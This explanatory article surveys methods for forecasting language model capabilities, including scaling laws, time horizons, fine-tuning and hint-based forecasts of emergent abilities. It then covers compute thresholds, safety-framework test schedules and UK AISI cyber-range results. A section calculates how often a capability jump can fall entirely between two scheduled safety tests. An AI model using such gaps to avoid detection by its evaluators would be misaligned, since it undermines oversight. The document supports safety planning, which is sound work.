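Loss predicts benchmark scores much more dependably when models are trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) relies on earlier evidence that such models have the same capabilities at the same loss, even if their architectures differ. Changing the data breaks this link, and better data seem to account for much of the progress in pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of data and recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given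 score by a factor of 12, while newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. These runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOPs and were tested on fairly easy benchmarks, so the factors may not hold for large models. But a forecaster who fits a curve to old models and applies it to a new one is usually assuming that the data haven't changed.

### Pooling models from many developers

A single model family often has only three to five sizes, too few to show the shape of a curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto) pools 77 public models from 21 families instead of training new ones. It reduces the models' scores on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, to three components that explain about 97% of the variance. The largest, a weighted average of all the scores, explains nearly 80% by itself,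 and the other two emphasise reasoning and programming.

The method links these components to compute and to a target test with three equations:

$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^{\mathsf T} S_m, \qquad S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\mathsf T} S_m + \alpha$$

*B* is the result of model *m* on standard benchmark *i*, *S* is the model's list of component values, *C* is its training compute and *E* is its result on the target test. The constants *θ* and *ν* are specific to each model family *f*, so families may differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. The function σ⁻¹ converts a score *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

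Converting scores to log-odds straightens an S-shaped curve. Suppose a model family scores 5% on the target test at one scale and 12% with ten times the compute. The log-odds rise from −2.94 to −1.99, so two further tenfold increases should take them to −1.04 and −0.09, or scores of 26% and 48%. Plotted as percentages, these scores could look like a sudden jump.

Using this method, Ruan and colleagues found that some abilities described as emergent follow a smooth S-curve, and that models smaller than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 were enough to predict the scores of larger ones. They also fitted a curve to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and used it to predict GPT-4's scores on tests of AI agents. They placed GPT-4 on the curve using its scores on ordinary benchmarks, because OpenAI had not published its training compute, so the prediction was not a forecast from scale. It is useful to someone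 who has a finished model and wants to avoid expensive agent tests.

A model has no benchmark scores before it is trained, so a forecaster must estimate *S* from compute. This requires *θ* and *ν* for the model's family, which must be estimated from the results of at least two earlier models in that family. If the developer changes the recipe, the old values may no longer apply.

Polo, Somerstep and colleagues try to reduce this requirement in *Sloth* (2025). They also model benchmark scores as determined by a few hidden skills, which grow with model size and training tokens at an efficiency that differs between families. Because scores on different benchmarks are correlated, they can combine information from 12 benchmarks and need fewer models from each family. The forecaster still needs some information about the new family, and can only forecast benchmarks in the data.

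### The best score at a given compute

Most people use models that have gone through further training after pretraining, which can raise scores by very different amounts. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore asked how high a score developers can reach after this further training, given the compute they spent on pretraining. They used results from about 7,000 model checkpoints. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped boundary that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute should fall below:

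$$q(z) = y_0 + H\,\sigma(a + \beta z), \qquad z = \log_{10} C$$

Here *y*₀ is the lowest level of the boundary, *H* is its total rise, and *a* and *β* set where it rises and how steeply. Using the 98th percentile instead of the best score keeps a few unusual models from determining the boundary.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOPs | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 82.8% | Some, mainly in the earliest comparison |
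| BBH | Difficult BIG-Bench tasks | 70.0% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56.3% | Little |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | Keeps rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Little |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Little |

To test the boundaries, Zhang and colleagues fitted each one to models from one period and counted how many models from the next period stayed below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. However, boundaries that are much too high would also pass this test, because the share can't exceed 100%. On a second measure, which also penalises boundaries for being too high, the S-curve did about 21% better on newer models than a flat line that ignores compute, averaged over all six benchmarks.

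The researchers also compared periods only over the range of compute that both covered, so the test did not extend the curves to larger budgets. The last period ended in March 2025. Stable boundaries are therefore evidence that the link between compute and attainable score can last for some months, but they are not evidence that it holds at ten times the compute.

Mathematics is the clearest exception. Newer models kept exceeding the boundary fitted to older ones, probably because training after pretraining matters more for mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, models straight out of pretraining were already close to the boundary, but on competition mathematics and instruction-following they were far below it. A forecast based on the old boundary would have overestimated the pretraining compute needed to reach a given mathematics score.

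### Time horizons

Another approach extrapolates over calendar time instead of compute. METR gives mostly software tasks to skilled people and to AI models, and measures each task's length by the time successful people took. It then fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

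AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the measure, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that the model succeeded about half the time on the kind of tasks METR tested that took people about that long. It doesn't mean that the model can work for that long, or that it would succeed on half of everything a person does in that time.

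Time horizons can be used to compare models whose abilities hardly overlap. The newsletter Understanding AI compares GPT-2, which could do tasks that take a person about two seconds, with GPT-5, whose horizon is about three hours, or 5,400 times longer. It projected that, if the horizon doubles every six or seven months, models will be able to do tasks that take a person a month, or 160 working hours, in 2028.

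The estimates for individual models are imprecise. According to *The Autonomous Frontier*, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 11 times the lower, or about three and a half doublings. At one doubling every seven months, that is two years of progress. Longer tasks are also harder to measure, because a test needs many of them and people have to complete each one first.

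The trend can change. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 by the estimate in *The Autonomous Frontier*, and Opus 4.5 had more than twice that in November. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR published forecasts for the year. About a month later, she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Extrapolating from dates assumes that compute, data and techniques will keep improving at the old pace, which is a strong assumption.

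Critics also question how well success on METR's tasks carries over to real work. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the recent AI-written code changes that passed the automated tests in a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Other notes from 2026 discuss misreadings of the time horizon and the effect of modelling choices on the estimates. Forecasters also can't use task length to predict which particular tasks of a given length a model will be able to do.

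The trend over time depends on the test. Epoch AI checked whether progress had accelerated on four measures of capability and found that it had on three, starting around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggested that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on these conditions.

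The trend also depends on the developer. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress on Epoch's combined index of benchmark scores roughly doubled in speed for OpenAI's models in 2024, but for Anthropic's only in late 2025. On this view, the second speed-up could have the same cause as the first, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving later at Anthropic. Extending either company's trend from before its speed-up would have underestimated its later progress.

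### The 2026 acceleration in loss

The trend in pretraining loss has also been unstable over time. The OpenAI losses that Pachocki published began to fall about seven times faster in February 2026. Cotra and Denain put the old rate at 0.022 a year. At that rate, going from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years, compared with about 11 months at the new rate.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 had known that a model with a loss of 0.76 would produce groundbreaking mathematics, as OpenAI later reported. OpenAI's loss was then still close to GPT-4's, so the forecaster would have extended the trend and expected this in about 2032, but it happened in 2026.

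The cause of the acceleration is less clear. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the accumulated research gains and a backlog of unused compute then arrived together. If so, the fast decline could be partly a one-time catch-up, and extending the new rate would be as risky as extending the old one. Measurement problems could also contribute. *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that OpenAI's held-out sample is small and that the numbers may not correct for a change in how GPT-4o and later models split text into tokens, though its author doubts that an artefact explains the shape of the curve.

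The cause determines which forecasts fail. If OpenAI simply used much more compute, a forecast based on dates would be too late, but one based on compute could still be right. If better data and techniques lowered the loss at the same compute, both forecasts would be too late. The published chart plots loss against dates, so it can't distinguish between these causes. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis.

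机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and many used far less. Anyone who assumed larger compute budgets would have placed these models' capabilities at too high a scale.

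Even an accurate prediction of a model's pretraining loss would not account for the effect of later training on its scores. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's reply to Pachocki in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a combined index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 compared with 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A curve from loss to score fitted to models with little reinforcement learning would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

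### What the forecaster must already have

All these methods need an existing benchmark on which at least some models score above chance. A score of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so it can't be a point on the straight line in Ruan's method. On a four-option test, models that guess score about 25% whatever their size, so there is no slope to extend. A forecaster can fit an S-curve to such scores, but they are consistent with a rise that starts at twice the current scale or at a thousand times that scale.

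Time horizons only partly solve this problem. A model that fails every month-long task can still have a measurable horizon because it completes shorter ones, and researchers can extend the trend to a month. But they then have to assume that month-long tasks are harder versions of the short ones and don't require an ability that no model has shown.

Within these limits, the methods can be useful. Suppose smaller models score 5% and 12% on a particular test, and the developer trains the next model with the same recipe and ten times the compute. A reasonable forecast for its score is 26%. The forecast becomes less reliable if the increase in compute is larger or the training data changes. If the smaller models all score zero, the forecaster needs evidence other than their scores on that test.

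## Forecasting abilities that small models do not yet show

If every available model scores near zero on a test, very different curves fit the results equally well. On AIME, the school mathematics competition, the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters got about 0.2% and 0.7% of answers right over thousands of attempts per problem. An S-curve through exactly those two scores would reach 22% at 32 billion parameters, where the actual model scored 12%. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the same two small models with only ten attempts per problem, and that curve predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

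Luck could account for much of that error. The test uses 60 AIME problems with ten attempts at each, and in those 600 attempts the smallest model gets about one answer right on average and sometimes none. If it gets none and the next model gets a few, the best-fitting curve is the steepest one possible, which rises to 100% almost immediately.

Forecasts of the loss are ambiguous in the same way, even though the loss is never at a floor in small models. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published series of models and searched for every curve that fitted the losses at least as well as the one the standard procedure returned. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each series. The compute predicted to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the highest and lowest curves. Part of this gap arose because the standard procedure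 often stopped short of the best fit. But on an artificial series, the predictions of two curves within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75.

Losses do at least give a slope. To get one from models at the floor, researchers mostly make the test easier until small models start to score, and then work out how a larger model would do without the help. (Slice-and-Sandwich instead relies on opposite trends among easy and hard questions.)

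### Fine-tuning on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, set themselves the problem of finding the point at which models will rise above chance, using only models that haven't. They measured scale by pretraining loss, which let them use checkpoints from one training run instead of training many models. They described the score as a flat line with a bend in it:

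$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E - L,\,0) + B$$

Here *L* is the model's loss, *B* is the chance score, *A* is the slope after the bend, and *E* is the loss at which the score starts to rise above chance.

They experimented on OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned checkpoints on GSM8K problems or MMLU questions, the scores kept the same bent shape, but the bend moved towards weaker models. More training examples moved it further. With *D* examples, the bend followed

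$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Suppose the score starts to rise at a loss of 2.1 with 10,000 training examples, 2.0 with 1,000 and 1.9 with 100. If *α* is 1, each tenfold cut in examples lowers *E* by 0.1. If we treat a prompt with ten worked examples as a training set of ten, a model given only that prompt should need a loss of 1.8. Snell and colleagues make their forecast this way, setting *D* to the number of examples in the prompt. Values up to about ten times that number made little difference.

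The researchers gave more weight to the runs with the fewest examples, often a few hundred, because these are closest to the value the law has to extrapolate to. They also added a constant for trivial gains, such as the 2.6% of the GSM8K test that a model gets right by always giving the most common answer in the training set.

For the main test, they fitted the law only to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, all of which were at or very near the floor. They used the larger models to find the true bend. The forecast of *E* was within 0.1 nats of the true value on all four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical).

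Snell's team then removed the best checkpoints from the fit to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the first model to score above the floor had used 4.3 times the compute of the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

A tolerance of 0.1 nats is also more generous than it sounds. By Kaplan's law for compute, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 2.8 times the compute. On CoLA and CommonsenseQA, a forecast that barely met the tolerance could therefore be wrong by more than its own lead. The main forecasts were well within the tolerance, but the leads come from the earliest forecasts that met it. On GSM8K, a forecast from one set of checkpoints failed although one from a weaker set had succeeded, which the researchers attributed to noise.

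The order of two emergence points may be easier to forecast than the points themselves. OpenLLaMA's two versions differ only in their training text. The law correctly predicted from small models alone that the second version would start improving on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. Knowing the order may be enough for a developer choosing between two datasets.

Snell and colleagues also forecast an upturn in performance that had not yet been observed. On APPS, a hard set of programming problems, Llama 2 scored 0.04% at 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.16% at 70 billion. After fine-tuning all three sizes, they predicted that its score would start to climb from near zero at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. There is no Llama 2 of that size, so the prediction remains untested.

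Snell's team don't know why fine-tuning moves the bend. It might bring out something the model has already learned or speed up the learning itself. The difference could matter for the forecast, because a small model might learn a shortcut from a few hundred examples that larger models never use, and the law would then reflect the shortcut. They also expect fine-tuning to help less on tasks that combine many skills, such as those for AI agents.

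### Giving away part of the solution

Van Adrichem's team gave the models part of the solution during the test, without changing the models themselves. They call the amount of help the hint level, *H*, where *H* = 0 is the ordinary test. They tried three kinds of hint.

In truncation, the prompt contains the first part of a worked solution. For the baker problem, a model might see "Four trays of 12 make 48 rolls. Selling 30 leaves" and have to finish from there. In masking, the prompt contains the whole solution with some words hidden at random, so *H* = 0.5 leaves half the words readable.

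Logit mixing needs a second, stronger model, the teacher. Logits are the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. At every step, the researchers add the two models' logits and draw the next token from the result:

$$s_H = z_{\text{model}} + H\,z_{\text{teacher}}$$

If the small model's logits favour a wrong token by 2 and the teacher's favour the right one by 4, the two preferences cancel at *H* = 0.5, and above that the right token has the higher combined logit.

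GSM8K comes with worked solutions. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of very hard questions from many fields, the researchers had stronger models, mainly Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, write them. They then had a model rewrite each solution to stop before the final answer. A search found that 4 of 600 AIME solutions and 2 of 1,760 HLE solutions still stated the answer.

The best data came from Delphi, a series of increasingly large models that Will Held and the open-source Marin project released in 2026. The models have 447 million to 25 billion parameters and were trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. On GSM8K questions without hints, those trained with less than about 10²² FLOPs scored near zero. When the prompt included a solution with half its words masked, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly as more of the solution was shown,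 and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones at every hint level.

More help therefore had much the same effect as more compute, and van Adrichem and colleagues put both into one formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\big(F,\; L + (A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

*C* is the logarithm of training compute, or of the parameter count where the compute isn't public, and σ is an S-curve from 0 to 1. *F* is the floor, *A* is the ceiling and *L* is the level from which the S-curve starts.

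Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 inside the inner brackets and a full hint adds 5. A hint of 0.3 then has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, so a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs and given a hint of 0.9 should score the same as a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs and given no hint. The forecaster can measure both effects on small models by varying the model size and the hint level separately. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, Andy Jones found a similar pattern in board games in 2021, where a larger board shifted the curve of performance against compute without changing its shape.

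### How well the hints worked

The formula used logit mixing and only Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, and it forecast the GSM8K score of the 10²³-FLOP model to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. An S-curve fitted to the same models' ordinary scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points. An S-curve fitted to the ordinary scores of only the three smallest models gave a forecast that was too high.

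For the other families, which had no suitable outside teacher, van Adrichem's team averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. Based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the averaged forecast of the 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score was off by 3.0 points, while the ordinary curve was off by 88. The averaged forecast was closer than the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. Across all families and benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

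These forecasts are sensitive to which runs go into the fit. The researchers repeated the logit-mixing forecast with nine sets of small models. The average error was 3.3 points with three seeds at most sizes and 10.2 points with only the original run at each size. Forecasting across three tenfold increases in compute magnifies any error in the slope. In the invented example, if the fit gave a slope of 1.3 per tenfold increase instead of 1.5, a forecast that should have been 26% would come out at 16%. Extra seeds at small sizes take little compute compared with a run of 10²³ FLOPs, but most published model families have only one seed per size.

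Each kind of hint also has its own bias. On Delphi, when the target had more than ten times the compute of the largest model in the fit, masking gave forecasts that were much too low and truncation gave forecasts that were much too high. Averaging the two gave good forecasts only because the errors happened to be similar in size, which may not hold on another test. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs also used the hints poorly, scoring at most 12% under truncation even when the prompt contained the whole solution except the final answer.

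Logit mixing can go wrong in the opposite way, because a weak model may follow the teacher more readily than a strong one. With a larger Qwen2.5 model as the teacher, the smaller Qwen2.5 students did better on AIME than the larger students at intermediate hint levels. At *H* = 1, on steps where the teacher and student disagreed, the teacher's choice prevailed 51% of the time with the 0.5-billion-parameter student but only 37% of the time with the 7-billion one, whose logits were more spread out. Rescaling the teacher's logits reduced the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, though the researchers chose this correction after seeing the problem.

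Some kinds of help are useless for forecasting. Suppose that the evaluator hands over the right answer with probability *H* and otherwise lets the model try. Its accuracy is then

$$H + (1-H) \times \text{accuracy without help}$$

Every model that scores zero without hints scores exactly *H* with them, so the easier test can't tell these models apart. Van Adrichem and colleagues proved that no forecaster can do better with hints of this kind than with the original scores alone. Hints can improve forecasts only if better models make better use of them.

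### Likelihoods and repeated attempts

Alternatively, evaluators can keep the same test but measure something finer than the score, such as the probability that a model assigns to the correct solution. They can also allow many attempts per problem. A model that solves a problem once in 5,000 tries on average has an ordinary score of practically zero, but an 86% chance of solving the problem at least once in 10,000 tries.

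Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried both on 128 GSM8K problems, using Pythia models and their checkpoints. They wrote pass@*k* for the chance of solving a problem at least once in *k* attempts, averaged over the problems, and fitted

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) = E_0 + \frac{C_0}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where *C* is training compute and the three constants depend on *k*. With one attempt per problem, the fitted *E*₀ was about 2. Taken literally, this means that no amount of compute would raise the score above about 14%, which later models have long since passed. With 100 attempts, *E*₀ fell to zero and the law became a plain power law.

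One test of the law held out the result of the largest model, which had 12 billion parameters, and tried to forecast it. The forecast was reliable only if the fit included a checkpoint with at least about a hundredth of that model's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the checkpoint needed at least about a thirtieth. More attempts made the curve simpler but didn't extend the range of the forecast.

In a third law, they replaced compute with the probability that a model gives to the reference solutions. The law's constants stayed nearly the same even when they fitted it only to checkpoints with 100,000 times less compute than the target, and its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the other laws. But that probability has to be measured on the model itself, so anyone forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet must first predict it.

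A finer measure can also rank models differently from the score people care about. Van Adrichem's team chose seven models with AIME scores below 1% and another seven with HLE scores of 3% or less, and determined their true order from a very large number of attempts. Ranking the models by their loss on the reference solutions gave a rank correlation with the true order of 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on HLE. Ranking them by pass@*k* gave the right order on AIME for up to 50 attempts, but on HLE the correlation fell from 0.62 with 5 attempts to 0.05 with 50. A model that occasionally solves many different problems can be worse at solving them on the first attempt.

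The researchers also treated extra attempts as a kind of hint, counting each doubling of *k* as one unit of *H* in their joint formula. This generally improved on the ordinary curve but did worse than truncation and masking.

Repeated attempts at a long task may all fail. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports that models straight out of pretraining typically fail agentic coding tasks, which take many steps and tool calls, however often they try. The researchers therefore take a successful run by a stronger model, stop it just before the decisive step, and let the smaller model continue from there. They then check whether any of *K* continuations solves the task. This method is similar to truncation, but it uses a record of actions instead of a written solution.

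### The Delphi team's own forecast

Before training the largest Delphi model, Held and the Marin team published a forecast of its loss, using a scaling law fitted to models with at most 1/300 of its compute. The forecast was off by less than 0.2%, according to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one of the smaller models. *Meta Models* (2026) compares the team's forecast with other predictors on the seven Delphi runs of 10²¹ FLOPs or more. The average error was 0.018 nats for the team's forecast, 0.149 for a plain fit of Hoffmann's formula, and 0.009 for a general-purpose network for making predictions from small tables. The network was applied after the larger runs had finished.

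The Delphi team forecast benchmark scores from loss. For GSM8K, they measured how many bits per byte a model needs to predict the worked solutions. This number falls steadily as models get larger, even while accuracy is near chance. They extended that curve to the larger models and converted it to accuracy with an S-curve. They fitted the S-curve to other open models, such as Qwen 3 and Llama 3, because Delphi's own scores stay near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs.

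Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated this procedure on the same ladder. Without the outside models, it predicted scores near zero at every scale and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. With eleven outside models, the S-curve was accurate, but forecasts from the smaller Delphi models were still poor. The 10²³-FLOP model is near the steepest part of the S-curve, where a small error in bits per byte causes a large error in accuracy. A company training the most capable model in the world would also have no stronger models to fit the S-curve to.

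Signals from inside the network might make it possible to forecast an ability without using its score. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* used the time when an earlier mechanism formed to predict when induction heads would appear in a given run. The correlation was 0.977, and the typical warning was 975 training steps. The best rule that used only the loss had the same correlation but gave 50 steps of warning. Like other progress measures, this one requires knowing the mechanism in advance, while estimates from function vectors need some correct answers.

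### What the methods need

All of these forecasts require an existing test. Fine-tuning needs a few hundred solved examples, truncation and masking need a correct solution to every problem, and repeated attempts need an easy, reliable way to check answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect tests with verified, readable solutions to become harder to build as models improve, because the models will already do well on most problems that people can solve and explain.

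There are also few proper scaling ladders for testing the methods. Of the five model families in the hinting study, only Delphi came from a single data recipe designed for scaling. When a forecast for Qwen or Gemma is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the formula failed or the models differed in something besides size. Snell's forecasts mostly come from one family, and the longest successful one extrapolated about fourfold. The Delphi forecast spans a thousandfold increase, but it covers only one benchmark and one ladder, and the researchers already had the large model's score when they designed the method.

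Most of the tests also consist of single questions with short answers. Forecasts would save the most money on long tasks with tools, since van Adrichem's team estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. They suggest replaying part of a successful attack as the hint, but have not tried hints on any safety evaluation. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) studies how to predict whether a stronger model will develop a particular kind of misbehaviour after fine-tuning on a given dataset. One of its methods uses the results of weaker models trained on the same data. Here too, the forecaster starts with a definition of the misbehaviour and ten sample questions.

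None of these methods uses a toy model. The bent line and the S-curve describe the shape of the scores, and their constants come from experiments on the task itself. Snell's team could forecast when OpenLLaMA would begin to solve GSM8K problems without estimating how often arithmetic helps to predict web text, which the quantization model requires. But they needed GSM8K to do it, and for an ability that nobody has thought to test, there are no examples for fine-tuning or solutions to turn into hints. The toy models don't supply them.

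## Capability forecasts in safety planning

Governments and AI companies have to decide which models to test, and when, before anyone knows what those models can do. Their rules therefore rely on forecasts, most of which are much cruder than the ones researchers make from scaling ladders.

### Thresholds in FLOPs

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, about four times PaLM's training compute. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report on each such model when they release it.

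Neither compute threshold marks a scale at which a dangerous ability is known to appear. Lawmakers use compute as a filter because developers know the figure before training starts and can't avoid the filter by testing poorly for dangerous abilities. The filter relies on a forecast that such abilities will rarely appear in models below the thresholds.

A fixed compute threshold forecasts capability less well each year. If the gains from newer data and newer recipes in Patel and Han's small training runs multiply, a model just under the threshold can match a model from two years earlier trained with 3.5 times the threshold's compute. By McCandlish's account, most Claude models released in 2026 used too little compute to be "frontier models" under California law, unless the law's broader way of counting compute changes the totals. The European rule depends less on its threshold because the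 Commission can also designate a smaller model based on other evidence, such as benchmark results or number of users.

### Schedules for testing

Companies' safety frameworks mostly tie safeguards to a model's abilities instead of its training compute. For example, a company may promise stricter protections once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The company then has to test its models often enough to notice when one reaches that threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, and these frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

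Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scheduled tests by effective compute, which counts better techniques as extra compute. For example, using three times the compute with techniques that are three times as efficient is a ninefold rise. The first version required tests at every fourfold rise and at least every three months. In October 2024 the company changed the second condition to "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements", because the three-month rule had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, set the interval at a twofold rise, and Google DeepMind's, from 2024, aimed for sixfold. These differences suggest that nobody had a good method for choosing the interval.

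Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has no compute trigger. The company promises a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" and a separate analysis whenever it publicly deploys a model it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For models used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of the company determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

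These are judgements about a finished model, so they need no forecast of scale. But the policy's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on a forecast, because one way to cross it is for AI progress to run at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic can only recognise the doubling if it has a decent estimate of how fast progress would be without that help.

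### What fits between two tests

Suppose that a company tests each time effective compute has risen by a factor *r*, and that some ability goes from a 10% success rate to 90% while effective compute rises by a factor *w*. If *w* is smaller than *r*, the whole jump can happen between two tests. If the jump is equally likely to start anywhere on a logarithmic scale, the chance of this is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\ln w}{\ln r}$$

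If developers test a model each time its effective compute rises fourfold, a capability jump that takes one doubling will start and finish between two tests half the time. At least one test will always fall within a jump that takes a fourfold rise or more.

Tests scheduled by calendar are harder to judge this way, because the growth in compute between tests depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic's policy gives a ninefold rise per year as an example of ordinary progress, and an 81-fold rise as the doubled rate. A test every six months would then follow a threefold rise at the ordinary rate and a ninefold rise at the doubled rate.

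| Rise in effective compute over which the ability appears | Tests at every 3× | Tests at every 4× | Tests at every 9× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| 2× | 37% | 50% | 68% |
| 3× | 0% | 21% | 50% |
| 4× | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| 10× | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table gives the chance that the whole jump falls between two tests. This would not have happened with GPT-3's three-digit addition. On the smooth curve that fits its scores, going from 10% to 90% takes about 28 times the compute, so with a test at every fourfold increase, at least two would fall within the jump. In the toy model of Okawa and colleagues, a task that needs ten skills goes from 10% to 90% within a 2.9-fold increase in training, and the whole jump would fall between two tests spaced fourfold apart 23% of the time.

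A test inside the jump also needs enough questions to pick up a low success rate.

Companies can leave a safety margin by acting before a dangerous capability appears. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between current models and a dangerous threshold. After a test found no warning signs, the company could train with up to four times the effective compute before testing again and still have a factor of 1.5 to spare. Such a buffer requires an easier warning test that models pass with at most one-sixth of the effective compute needed for the dangerous task. For GPT-3, three-digit addition would have given adequate warning of longer sums, because it appeared in models with 13 times fewer parameters. But nobody could have known beforehand that the gap would be 13-fold rather than threefold.

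Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that its 2024 tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It judged the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later. It dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024. A margin is still worth having, but choosing its size requires the kind of forecast that the margin was supposed to make unnecessary.

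### Cyber skills that arrived early

The clearest recent cases of AI capabilities exceeding expectations come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests leading models before and after release. AISI measures hacking skill with separate short tasks and with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack on its own over many steps.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that the best models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

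Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts but did not finish a second range. A later checkpoint of the same model, also tested by AISI, finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

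AISI also spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 of its completed runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never solved it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

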